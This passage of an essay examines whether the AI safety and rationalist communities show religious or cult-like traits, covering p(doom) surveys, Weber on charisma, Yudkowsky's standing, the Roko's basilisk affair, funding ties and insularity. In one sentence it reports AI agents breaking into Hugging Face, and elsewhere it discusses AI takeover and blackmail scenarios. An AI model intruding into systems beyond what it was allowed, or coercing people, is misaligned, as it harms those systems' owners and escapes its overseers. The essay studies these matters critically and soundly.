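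The November change still deserves some suspicion. METR's figure was rough, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought that much of the news had been available for months. This dissent came within days, from someone who had attended the same Solstice event and expects the same catastrophe.

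The revisions concern when powerful AI will arrive, and far less often whether it will kill people. When a reader of the January post asked the writer how his p(doom) had changed, the writer replied that he did not track it closely, and that bad news about governance and good news about technical work roughly cancelled out. None of these updates specifies an observation that would bring the estimated danger close to zero. The forecasters are much less specific about this danger, the claim that frightens the public most, than about their dates.

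### What researchers outside the community think

The religious explanation would be stronger if only people who attend Solstice gatherings feared AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The survey measured a policy preference, and a researcher might want a slower pace because of jobs or cyberattacks. Still, it seems unlikely that a few hundred people in Berkeley account for a view held by most of the researchers surveyed.

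The largest source of estimates of the probability of extinction is an older survey. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group with roots in the rationalist community, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered one question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment gave a median probability of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Insiders wrote the questions, and only about 15 per cent of the people contacted took part, so the results may overrepresent those who were worried. The survey also predates most of what AI can now do, so its results are now mainly of historical interest.

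Other groups give low but far from negligible estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants, specialists in existential risk gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a median probability of 4.75 per cent, according to Shendruk. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions, gave about 0.4 per cent, and neither group changed its estimate much after months of debate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the average forecast of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 on the prediction site Metaculus was 5 per cent in March 2026, with about three points due to AI. People at a public event at Harvard about the danger gave a median near 50 per cent before it began, but people who choose to attend such an event are a poor sample of any wider group.

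Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an agent people might fail to control. Only 21 per cent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that agents with very different goals would all seek power and resources, and the least worried experts were also the least familiar with basic AI safety concepts. This could mean that learning about these concepts makes people more worried, as AI safety advocates tend to conclude. It is just as possible that people who are already worried read more about them, as people concerned with religious questions read more theology.

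Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks the numbers are irrelevant because the AI industry has set the terms of the debate. He reports that Geoffrey Hinton, asked on the BBC about an Anthropic researcher's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade, called it "not unreasonable", and that the interviewer could hardly respond. Ball is right that fame is no substitute for an argument. But Hinton left Google to speak freely, and it is hard to see him as a salesman for the industry or a LessWrong convert.

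### When a prophecy fails

Critics who expect AI safety to survive any number of missed forecasts usually have in mind *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues described a small group around Dorothy Martin. Martin, who lived near Chicago, said that beings from space had told her of a great flood on 21 December 1954. A flying saucer was to rescue the faithful beforehand. Observers joined the group under false pretences. According to the book, when neither saucer nor flood appeared, the most committed members announced that their faith had saved the world, and began to seek publicity and converts as they never had before. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. In his account, believers who had given up jobs and possessions could not bear to be wrong, and winning converts eased their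 discomfort.

Thomas Kelly challenged the account in the *Journal of the History of the Behavioral Sciences* in 2025, using long-closed archival papers. He found that the group had sought converts well before the failed date, and that afterwards Martin recanted, the members dispersed and the recruiting soon stopped. The observers had also interfered. One invented psychic messages, and Henry Riecken, a co-author of the book, posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had triggered the decisive events. Kelly concludes that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. Martin did go on reporting messages from space for decades under another name, but one person's persistence doesn't show how groups generally respond to a failed prophecy.

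If Festinger was right, a missed date should make believers preach harder, and continued campaigning by AI safety advocates after a quiet 2027 and 2028 would be a symptom of cult-like belief. If Kelly is right, failure usually breaks a group up, and one that carries on needs some other explanation, such as money, friendship or the possibility that its members still have decent reasons. Neither account fits the record so far very well. Kokotajlo and Lifland's latest large error was to expect too little progress, too late, and they corrected it by changing their published numbers, which Martin's followers could not do because they had none.

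### How the charge fares on the three tests

Transhumanism certainly fits the religious pattern, since people in it hope for deliverance from death and a few have founded churches based on that hope. Many people in AI safety think catastrophe is possible, but not many are confident that it will happen. Even at a ceremony about extinction, the organiser thought that most of the audience was more hopeful than he was. Someone who donates mosquito nets need not believe in either deliverance from death or a possible AI catastrophe.

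The fairest comparison is with other movements that try to avert catastrophe, and AI safety looks fairly ordinary beside them. Icelanders held a funeral for a glacier in 2019, with a plaque addressed to the future. Disarmament campaigners have spoken of the end of the world for 80 years. AI safety differs mainly in that its members promise a paradise, which disarmament campaigners never did, and that they publish odds and grade their own predictions, which few campaigns or churches do.

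Whether the pattern makes a claim less reliable depends on the claim. The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have a public record of errors and corrections, so a legislator can weigh them like any other forecaster's. A p(doom) has no such record, and someone who fears extinction, hopes for immortality and has friends who feel the same could easily misjudge it in either direction. The number deserves about as much weight as the argument given for it.

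## Charismatic leaders and deference to them

Few people who worry about advanced AI have worked through the technical arguments themselves. Most rely to some degree on someone who has, and critics say that in these communities that person is usually Eliezer Yudkowsky. If the critics are right, many of the warnings about AI repeat Yudkowsky's and were not reached independently.

### Weber on charisma and what follows it

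The German sociologist Max Weber distinguished three grounds on which people accept someone's right to command. Under legal authority, they obey rules, and obey officials only within the limits of their office. Under traditional authority, they obey whoever holds a position that custom has made sacred. Under charismatic authority, they obey out of devotion to one person's exceptional qualities. *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (Weber, 1922) counts leaders as charismatic if their followers believe they have these qualities, whether or not they do. Weber put Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, in the same category as prophets and war heroes, while allowing that Smith might have been a swindler.

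In the pure case, a charismatic leader has disciples instead of officials. The disciples have no salaries, careers or fixed duties, and they live on gifts. The leader can overrule anything written down. But followers expect proof, such as victories or miracles, and will probably leave a leader who fails for long or brings them no benefit.

This arrangement cannot last, because disciples eventually want families and incomes, and leaders die. Weber listed six ways of finding a successor. The group can look for a person with the right signs, as Tibetan Buddhists look for a new Dalai Lama, or consult an oracle. The leader can name an heir, or the disciples can choose one. Charisma can pass down a family, or a ritual such as ordination can transfer it. Charisma transferred by ritual belongs to the office, and according to the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, a priest's acts are holy whatever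 the priest's morals. Meanwhile the disciples begin to earn a living from their calling, set training and tests for recruits, and become a clergy. Weber called this process the routinisation of charisma. It seldom goes smoothly because, as Weber observed, loyalty to the person tends to conflict with the authority of the office.

Weber also excluded influence gained through sex appeal or skill in discussion from his definition of authority. To show that Yudkowsky has authority in Weber's sense, a critic has to show that people do what he says because he is the one saying it, not just that thousands of people find him persuasive.

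### Yudkowsky's standing

Yudkowsky left school after the eighth grade and has no degree. His standing came from the Sequences and from a very long work of Harry Potter fan fiction, begun in 2010, whose hero reasons like a LessWrong reader. In June 2022 he published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He wrote there that, after two decades, humanity still had only one person capable of writing such a list, by which he meant himself.

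Some powerful people rate Yudkowsky nearly as highly. Gyges reproduces posts from 2023 in which Sam Altman credited him with helping DeepMind get funding and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that Yudkowsky's circle were too deep in "their sex cult" to be taken seriously, but also called him one of the century's most powerful philosophers. Gyges uses these posts as evidence that Yudkowsky leads the field from behind the scenes. They do show enormous influence, but Altman was praising him for having done more than anyone to speed up the technology that Yudkowsky wants governments to stop. Because his most powerful admirers do the opposite of what he asks, he has little authority in Weber's sense.

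Among rationalists, Yudkowsky's position is closer to that of an author of scripture. In 2011 volunteers began reposting the Sequences for group rereading, including *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*, and in July 2026 a reading group at Lighthaven advertised its 89th meeting. Weber thought that charisma could be awakened and tested but never taught, so the Center for Applied Rationality's workshops are a sign that routinisation is well advanced. Other people have for years been chief executive of MIRI, Yudkowsky's own institute. The winter ritual now has several organisers. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a hostile history, describes how Raymond Arnold had largely handed it over before returning to shape the 2025 event.

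Yudkowsky did little of this organising. Ozy Brennan reports in Asterisk that Yudkowsky has kept his distance from community-building since the first group house, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and rarely tells his fans to do anything. Brennan is a rationalist and may be inclined to be kind, but also grants that the Sequences are raw material for a cult. Their implicit promise is that readers who master an art of thinking will become brilliant, happy and important to the future of humanity. Brennan thinks many of the people this attracts want a trustworthy authority to remake their minds and give them a part in the plan. Yudkowsky did not want that role, and a few of them found others who did, including the leaders of the Zizians.

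LessWrong's readers also moved to other sites. When organisers surveyed them in 2016, 64 per cent of respondents said they regularly read Scott Alexander's blog, and 19 per cent said they regularly read Yudkowsky's Facebook page, where he then did much of his writing.

### The essays on cultishness

Yudkowsky anticipated the accusation in *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*, posted on 12 December 2007. The post opens with a report that Wikipedia's senior administrators had become obsessed with banning critics. Yudkowsky blamed human nature rather than a hidden flaw in the idea of an encyclopaedia. He argued that any group with an unusual goal drifts towards cultishness because its members are human, much as a house warms up in summer once the air conditioning is off. He thought that calling the goal "rationality" gave no protection, and cited the circle around the novelist Ayn Rand, which made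 reason its rallying cry.

Yudkowsky also thought people should ask how much cultishness there is and where, rather than "is this a cult?" Science has some too, since editors may favour a famous name, and journals counter this by hiding authors' names from reviewers. Treating cultishness as a matter of degree is sensible, and resembles the sociologists' practice of measuring tension by degree. His comparison with entropy is weaker. One reader pointed out that it holds only if there are more ways for a group to be cultish than to be sane, which Yudkowsky had not shown.

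A second essay, "Cultish Countercultishness", followed on 30 December. It warned against the opposite error of being so nervous about joining a cult that one avoids any group with unusual beliefs or anyone one admires. The warning is fair up to a point, but it also gives a member a ready reason to dismiss a friend's worry.

The essays count partly in his favour. They show that he understood the danger, and they gave members a vocabulary for complaining about him, which they used. In March 2009, within weeks of LessWrong's opening, members were voting up a post titled "Don't Revere The Bearer Of Good Info". But by his own argument, understanding the danger is useless without constant effort, and the essay describes almost none of the measures he had in mind. The forum faced its first serious test in 2010, and he handled it badly.

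### Roko's basilisk

The basilisk began as an argument that a LessWrong user called Roko posted in July 2010 about the kind of AI that Yudkowsky hoped someone would build. It would carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The LessWrong wiki's *Roko’s basilisk* preserves the core of the argument, which went more or less like this:

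1. Such an AI would want to have existed as early as possible, because it would prevent so much harm.
2. It would therefore want people in its past to have given all their spare income to the cause.
3. Nothing it does can cause anything in the past. But if people in the past could predict its behaviour accurately, they might give money to avoid a punishment they foresaw. An AI using timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's own proposal for agents whose choices are correlated, might therefore commit itself to punishing those who knew about the danger and held back.
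4. The threat only works on people who have thought about it, so reading the argument puts the reader at risk.

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind. Many later accounts reversed this, presenting the argument as a way to frighten people into donating. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, a LessWrong post of October 2015, found no example of anyone using it that way.

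Roko mentioned that one person at Yudkowsky's institute had suffered terrible nightmares over the idea. In reply, Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and told readers, partly in capitals, not to think about superintelligences that might blackmail them in enough detail to give those systems a motive. He said he was banning the post to prevent nightmares and avoid encouraging such blackmail, then deleted it along with the discussion and forbade the topic.

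The ban drew more attention to the basilisk. Members could not discuss the argument on their own forum, so they could not easily explain that most of them thought it was wrong. RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, became the main source on the affair, and its editors assumed that members accepted an idea their founder had tried so hard to suppress. In 2014 the web comic xkcd mentioned the basilisk and *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". By October 2015 the ban had lapsed, and the LessWrong post described it as a bad strategy.

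Yudkowsky later wrote that Roko's version had seemed obviously wrong to him, but that he had feared some variant of it might work. He gave good reasons to doubt that any variant would. Once the AI exists, punishing people would use up resources and gain it nothing. It would do better to let people believe the threat and never carry it out, and nobody can predict an unbuilt machine well enough to be blackmailed by it. His account fits his 2010 comment, which treated the general danger as real. So outsiders had some reason to think that the founder was frightened, though they were wrong about the members.

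The 2016 survey is the best evidence of how many members accepted Roko's argument. Of the 1,469 people who gave an opinion on it, 72 per cent called it incorrect, 23 per cent thought it correct in form but not in its conclusions, and 5 per cent, or 75 people, accepted it. Eight of those 75 had also said they did not know what the argument was. About 6 per cent of respondents had ever worried about it for a day or more. These figures would miss anyone the argument had already driven away, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the community was terrified of it.

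The episode does support the critics in one respect. Yudkowsky went beyond an editor's ordinary authority to remove an upsetting post. He asked members to trust his judgement of a danger that he would not let them examine, and for about five years the forum mostly complied.

### Kurzweil, Bostrom and MacAskill

Ray Kurzweil's authority rests on his forecasts and his inventions, which include a reading machine for the blind. He has readers and conference audiences but hardly any disciples. Weber's demand for proof applies most clearly to him, because he predicted human-level AI by 2029, which is now close. Recent progress has made that date look conservative to many forecasters who once found it absurd, so his reputation as a prophet is probably better than it was twenty years ago.

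Nick Bostrom drew authority from his post as a professor at Oxford, where he founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) presented many of the arguments Yudkowsky had made online in a form that academics and billionaires would read. The university closed the institute in April 2024, a year after his apology for the racist email. Although he was disgraced and lost his position, people who have never met him still use the book's terms, so the influence of its arguments presumably did not depend much on devotion to him.

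William MacAskill, also an Oxford philosopher, is closer to Weber's leader of exemplary character. He told people to give away much of their income and did so himself, which made the advice harder to dismiss. The fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, whom he had recruited, damaged this authority because followers who had admired MacAskill's judgement of people could see that it had failed. He apologised publicly and later left the board of the movement's main British charity. He still writes and people still read him, but effective altruists now criticise him as they would any other colleague. Weber predicted roughly this loss of authority for leaders whose proof of charisma fails, except that the organisations went on without MacAskill.

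### How openly members disagree

Two weeks after the "List of Lethalities", Paul Christiano published the fullest reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI and was among the field's most respected researchers. He listed 19 points of agreement, the first being that there is a good chance powerful AI will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, followed by a longer list of disagreements.

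Christiano's most important disagreement with Yudkowsky concerns learning from mistakes. Yudkowsky argues that humanity must get alignment right on the first critical try. Christiano accepted this but thought researchers could still learn from experiments and failures beforehand. He expected AI to improve gradually and to help with safety research well before it could overpower people. He called Yudkowsky's reasoning about how trained systems generalise "sloppy" and several of his conclusions "wildly overconfident". He also criticised Yudkowsky's forecasting record, noting that Yudkowsky had wrongly bet against the Higgs boson and had expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. Christiano thought that if Yudkowsky had made concrete predictions over the previous decade, he would have lost many of them to people like Christiano.

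LessWrong users made Christiano's post disagreeing with Yudkowsky one of the highest-rated in the forum's history. It is hard to imagine Ayn Rand's inner circle doing the same, since it publicly condemned her deputy Nathaniel Branden when she broke with him in 1968. But Christiano was unusually well placed to disagree. A LessWrong commenter once told Yudkowsky that his posts had led most readers less prominent than Christiano to conclude that they could not think properly about such matters and so should keep quiet.

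The pattern recurred in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. MacAskill found its arguments poor and complained that it had hardly adapted them to modern machine learning. Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk, objected that the case depended on a sudden leap in AI's abilities, which the book did little to defend. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, enjoyed most of it and recommended it to outsiders, but did not share its confidence. Scott Alexander was more sympathetic, though he found its fictional story of an AI takeover less convincing than the rest. Nearly all of these reviewers thought the danger was real, but they disputed how likely it was and what would follow from that.

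Their stated probabilities differ widely too.

| Person | Role | Probability | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founder of MIRI | More than 95% | Doom from AI |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Head of the AI Futures Project | About 70% | Catastrophic harm to humanity, stated in 2024 |
| Raymond Arnold | Founder of Secular Solstice | More than 50% | AI catastrophe, stated in 2025 |
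| Scott Alexander | Blogger | 33% | AI catastrophe, stated in 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher | 22% | AI takeover, stated in 2023 |
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | 10 to 25% | AI going catastrophically wrong |
| Toby Ord | Philosopher and co-founder of Giving What We Can | 10% | Existential catastrophe from AI within a century, stated in 2020 |
| Evan Hubinger | Head of alignment science at Anthropic | More than 10% | AI killing everyone within a decade, stated in 2026 |

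These people were answering different questions, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher whose estimate Duncan reports, gave a lower bound for a single decade and might give a much higher one for the century. In an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the risk at about 10 per cent, and the interviewer remarked that this was lower than many others' figures. The estimates don't cluster near Yudkowsky's, as we would expect if members simply took their numbers from him.

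But people who disagree about the answer can still defer to others about which question to ask. Everyone in the table treats a machine that escapes human control as the central danger, and nearly all of them met that idea through Yudkowsky, Bostrom or someone who had read them. Even their lowest estimates are far above the superforecasters' figure of about 0.4 per cent. Either these people know something the superforecasters don't, or a shared starting point pulls all their estimates up.

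Surveys have measured deference poorly. In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the EA Forum answered a questionnaire by the researcher Sam Clarke about whose views they relied on for AI timelines. They named many people, and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long quantitative report on the subject, was among the most common. The respondents were self-selected, and asking whom people defer to doesn't measure how much they defer. Brennan writes in Asterisk that many effective altruists defer to more experienced members and that the movement has widely criticised the habit. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor, whom Brennan interviewed, thinks that rationalists who distrust ordinary experts often end up letting someone else think for them.

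### Funders and company heads

A rival view is that the attention to Yudkowsky is out of date, because the people who matter are those who pay salaries. Early evidence for this comes from the transcript of an October 2013 meeting, which MIRI (2014) summarised. In it, Holden Karnofsky told Yudkowsky that he, Amodei and a colleague were often amazed at what MIRI was doing and thought its strategy was bad. Karnofsky went on to lead Open Philanthropy, for years the largest funder of AI safety, and Amodei went on to lead Anthropic. Between them, they have probably decided what more safety researchers work on than Yudkowsky has, and they disagreed with him before they had that power.

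Funders and company heads mostly hold what Weber called legal authority. Grant recipients and employees follow their instructions because of a contract, and need not believe that they are exceptional people. But company heads can inspire devotion too. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, a show of support that Yudkowsky has never received. Many of those employees also stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale, so it is unclear how much of this was loyalty.

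The rival view is therefore right about decisions but weaker on beliefs, since people feared AI in the way Yudkowsky taught them to when there was almost no money in doing so. The funders and founders adopted a set of problems that he had done much to define, but rejected his solution, which is to stop developing AI.

### What deference does to the evidence

Some people in these communities certainly defer to Yudkowsky. Deference seems strongest among newcomers and in parts of Berkeley, and weak among senior researchers, who contradict him in public and keep their jobs. Government scientists and academics who came to AI safety from elsewhere may have no reason to defer to him. The rationalists tolerate dissent rather well compared with Ayn Rand's circle or a start-up whose staff revere the founder. The worst counterexample is the ban on discussing Roko's basilisk, which covered one topic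 on one forum.

Even so, if ten people all learned about the problem from the Sequences, their warnings are not independent. Christiano's list is more useful to a legislator than another signature on a petition because he gives his reasons, rejects many of Yudkowsky's, and still concludes that the danger is serious.

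## Insularity in friendships, funding and argument

People who share a house, a funder and a reading list tend to make the same mistakes, so they can repeat one another's warnings even when nobody defers to a leader. Critics call all of this insularity, but a person can be isolated in one respect and not in another. A government scientist with no rationalist friends may rely on papers funded by a single foundation, while a programmer in a Berkeley group house may work for a bank.

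### Who the members are and whom they live with

Effective altruists survey themselves regularly, and 2,078 responded in 2024. Of the respondents, 68.8 per cent were men and 26.3 per cent were women. Three-quarters were White, and the median age was 31. Almost 30 per cent of those who named a university had attended one ranked in the top 25. Seventy per cent leaned left and 4.5 per cent leaned right. A quarter were vegan and another fifth were vegetarian.

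Some of this is normal for their line of work, since women also hold only about a quarter of US computing jobs. Their diet and politics differ much more from those of the general population. The survey probably over-represents committed members, and the number of people answering its gender question fell by about 40 per cent between 2022 and 2024. Recent recruits include more women and fewer White people than earlier ones, and the average age has risen by five years since 2014.

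No equivalent survey covers AI safety researchers. LessWrong's users are similar in some ways, according to *From paperclips to bombs*: 56.5 per cent work in computing, 67.1 per cent are atheists and 63.9 per cent accept consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results.

But people can resemble one another without being closed to outsiders. Nobody seems to have measured social insularity directly, by counting what share of members' friends, partners and housemates also belong, so the best available evidence is testimony. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that nearly every AI safety researcher in the Bay Area has close friends, colleagues and lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his team, told the magazine that it was much easier to take someone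 he already knew than to check "a random person from the internet".

Scientists in other fields also marry one another. A Stanford institute surveyed about 9,000 academics at leading American research universities in the 2000s and found that 36 per cent had an academic partner. In Berkeley, the overlapping ties that make it hard to leave can also discourage criticism. Someone who thinks a colleague's whole research programme is mistaken will find it harder to say so if they live together.

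### One large donor and its ties to the companies

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The *AI safety funder bulletin* compares it with other large donors to AI safety.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
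| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250 million |

Coefficient provided 82 per cent of what these four gave in 2025. Its share of all AI safety spending must be lower, because smaller donors, governments and AI companies also pay for research. Totals also depend on what people count. Transformer put Coefficient's grants in this area at just over $205 million from January 2024 to late 2025, far below the bulletin's figure for 2025 alone.

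If the forecasts for 2026 are right, Coefficient's share of the four will fall to about 59 per cent. That would make the field less dependent on one donor but more dependent on AI companies, since the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely in OpenAI shares. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), written before Anthropic's listing, said that the next wave of safety funding depended on two companies going public.

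The older donors have stakes in AI as well. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and major funder, both invested early in Anthropic. Austin Chen, who helps run a grant-making platform, suspects that both men's wealth is heavily tied to AI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen to the field's funding if the companies lost 80 per cent of their value. Coefficient's AI investments became public when Against Malaria Foundation announced in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) that some of the proceeds would buy mosquito nets.

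These investments complicate the common accusation that researchers exaggerate the danger because alarm attracts grants. A donor who owns shares in Anthropic would probably lose money if governments halted AI development, as Yudkowsky wants. The donor therefore benefits most from warnings serious enough to justify safety research but not serious enough to close the companies. Much of the field describes the danger in roughly those terms, but many people held these views before the shares were worth much, so the match doesn't show that money produced them.

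Personal ties connect the same institutions. When Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, its public notice disclosed that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with its head, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky joined the company in 2025. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith followed that November. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains that he had led the team that examined the funder's beliefs about AI and was leaving to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He also tells readers that he showed the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it.

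The groups that test AI models for danger belong to this network too. METR, one of the best known, began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Transformer found that METR's founder and several of its researchers had come from leading AI companies, and that it had also hired people from Coefficient, Longview and 80,000 Hours. By then Christiano was head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre and married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Redwood Research, which investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, according to Stan. Coefficient has ties to Anthropic, so Redwood was investigating the chief rival of a company linked to its own main funder.

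None of this shows that anyone falsified a finding, and Transformer's sources thought that people generally handled the conflicts in good faith. (Transformer disclosed in the article that it gets most of its own money from Coefficient.) But dependence on one funder can suppress criticism even when the funder never asks for silence. Two early-career researchers who criticised the methods of existential-risk research in 2021 reported losing friends, collaborators and mentors. Part of the quarrel was over whether effective altruist funders would stop supporting them and their institutions. A researcher who expects to lose funding may stay quiet without the funder knowing.

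### How the field decides what it knows

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, is the fullest critical description of the field's intellectual habits. An epistemic culture is the set of practices a group of specialists uses to decide what counts as knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues studied these practices in AI safety's online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They mainly argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. Their example is an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and spends the evenings reading safety research on the community's forums. The people who recruited this student also supply the arguments and the audience for any research the student goes on to do.

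Ahmed began the work in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's fund was giving money to the field. In Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), a podcast interview, Ahmed said that some computer science professors used these grants to buy time away from teaching without asking what beliefs motivated the funding. Ahmed also saw forum users advise one another not to mention a project's link to EA. Another podcast episode, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, describes a small, well-funded community whose members post research without peer review and build on one another's work very quickly.

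The study explains how a belief could spread through the field without much outside scrutiny. But it examined only one community, so it cannot show that AI safety is more closed than, say, AI ethics, the neighbouring field that deals with bias, privacy and other present harms. The critics also form a small circle. Ahmed's paper appeared in the same special issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the issue, told Hendrix that several of the papers had been hard to publish elsewhere and that the contributors had reviewed one another's work.

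AI safety researchers post a great deal on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Moderators read every newcomer's first contribution before it appears, and votes from established users count for more. Even people who work professionally on alignment must win the trust of existing members before they can join the Alignment Forum. The AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in ordinary machine-learning venues. According to Transformer, they typically answered that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy.

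The field's vocabulary separates it further. Members say they "update" when they change their minds, and call an idea that is dangerous to know an "infohazard". Every science has jargon, but here outsiders may also not know the ideas behind central arguments. Instrumental convergence, for example, is elementary to AI safety researchers, but most of the experts in Field's survey were unfamiliar with it. Safety researchers can also be unaware of work outside their field. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's inner workings, keep reinventing published methods.

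AI safety researchers have decent reasons for avoiding journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time when models change so quickly. Reviewers in computer science are overworked, and some have a chatbot do the review. For years, most academics also dismissed alignment as a fringe subject, so its researchers had little choice but to talk to each other.

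Outside checks on results matter more than peer review. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for such checks in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine did discuss their limitations or the remaining risk. The sample is so small that the statistical range for the true rate of independent checking extends to 28 per cent. Navaie also coded all the papers alone and included no comparison group. Replications are scarce in machine learning generally, so the result may reflect the larger field as much as alignment research.

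### The gap between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, come closer to measuring insularity. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 terms associated with safety and 102 associated with ethics. They then used a language model to remove papers that only mentioned these subjects in passing. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 45 per cent used only safety terms, 46 per cent only ethics terms and 9.5 per cent both. Roytburg and Miller labelled each author in the same way and mapped who had written with whom, keeping the 4,564 people who had at least two papers.

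They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people on the same side. Among collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent were with other safety researchers, and the figure for ethics was 68.2 per cent. Ethics researchers, who include some of the sharpest critics of AI safety's insularity, are nearly as insular by this measure.

The method inflates these percentages to some extent. An author's label comes from the same papers that create the links, so writing a paper together makes two people's labels more alike. Under these definitions, a pure safety author can never have written with a pure ethics author, because their joint paper would make at least one of them mixed. Mixed authors, who have used both vocabularies, make up 51 per cent of the regular contributors on the map, so the headline figure overstates how divided the field is.

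The most connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety to ethics. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a fragile elite. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the top 1 per cent still lay on 52.9 per cent of the chains. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few scientists write with a great many people, as happens in almost every field.

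Their figures on distance are similarly mixed. Within five steps, a chain of co-authors connects 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent if the field labels were random, which is evidence of separation. But the figure for pairs of ethics researchers is only 15.0 per cent, so by this measure they are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. At seven steps, the difference between pairs within a field and pairs across fields is no longer statistically significant.

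The study also leaves out the work critics complain about most. Conference proceedings contain no forum posts, and Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints. They measured the separation between safety and ethics researchers who publish at conferences, and people who never submit to them could be much more isolated.

### What forty agreeing experts are worth

Suppose that forty equally accurate experts each estimate the danger from AI, and a legislator takes the average. If their errors are unrelated, many of them will cancel out. If the experts all learned from the same books, the errors they share will survive the averaging. When the opinions of n experts have an average correlation of r, they carry the weight of

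n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts. The formula comes from comparing variances, which measure how widely estimates scatter. If one expert's estimate has variance v, the average of n correlated estimates has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, while the average of m independent estimates has variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula. Survey statisticians make the same correction when they interview several people from one neighbourhood.

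| Average correlation (r) | Weight of 40 experts | Weight of 400 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.25 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

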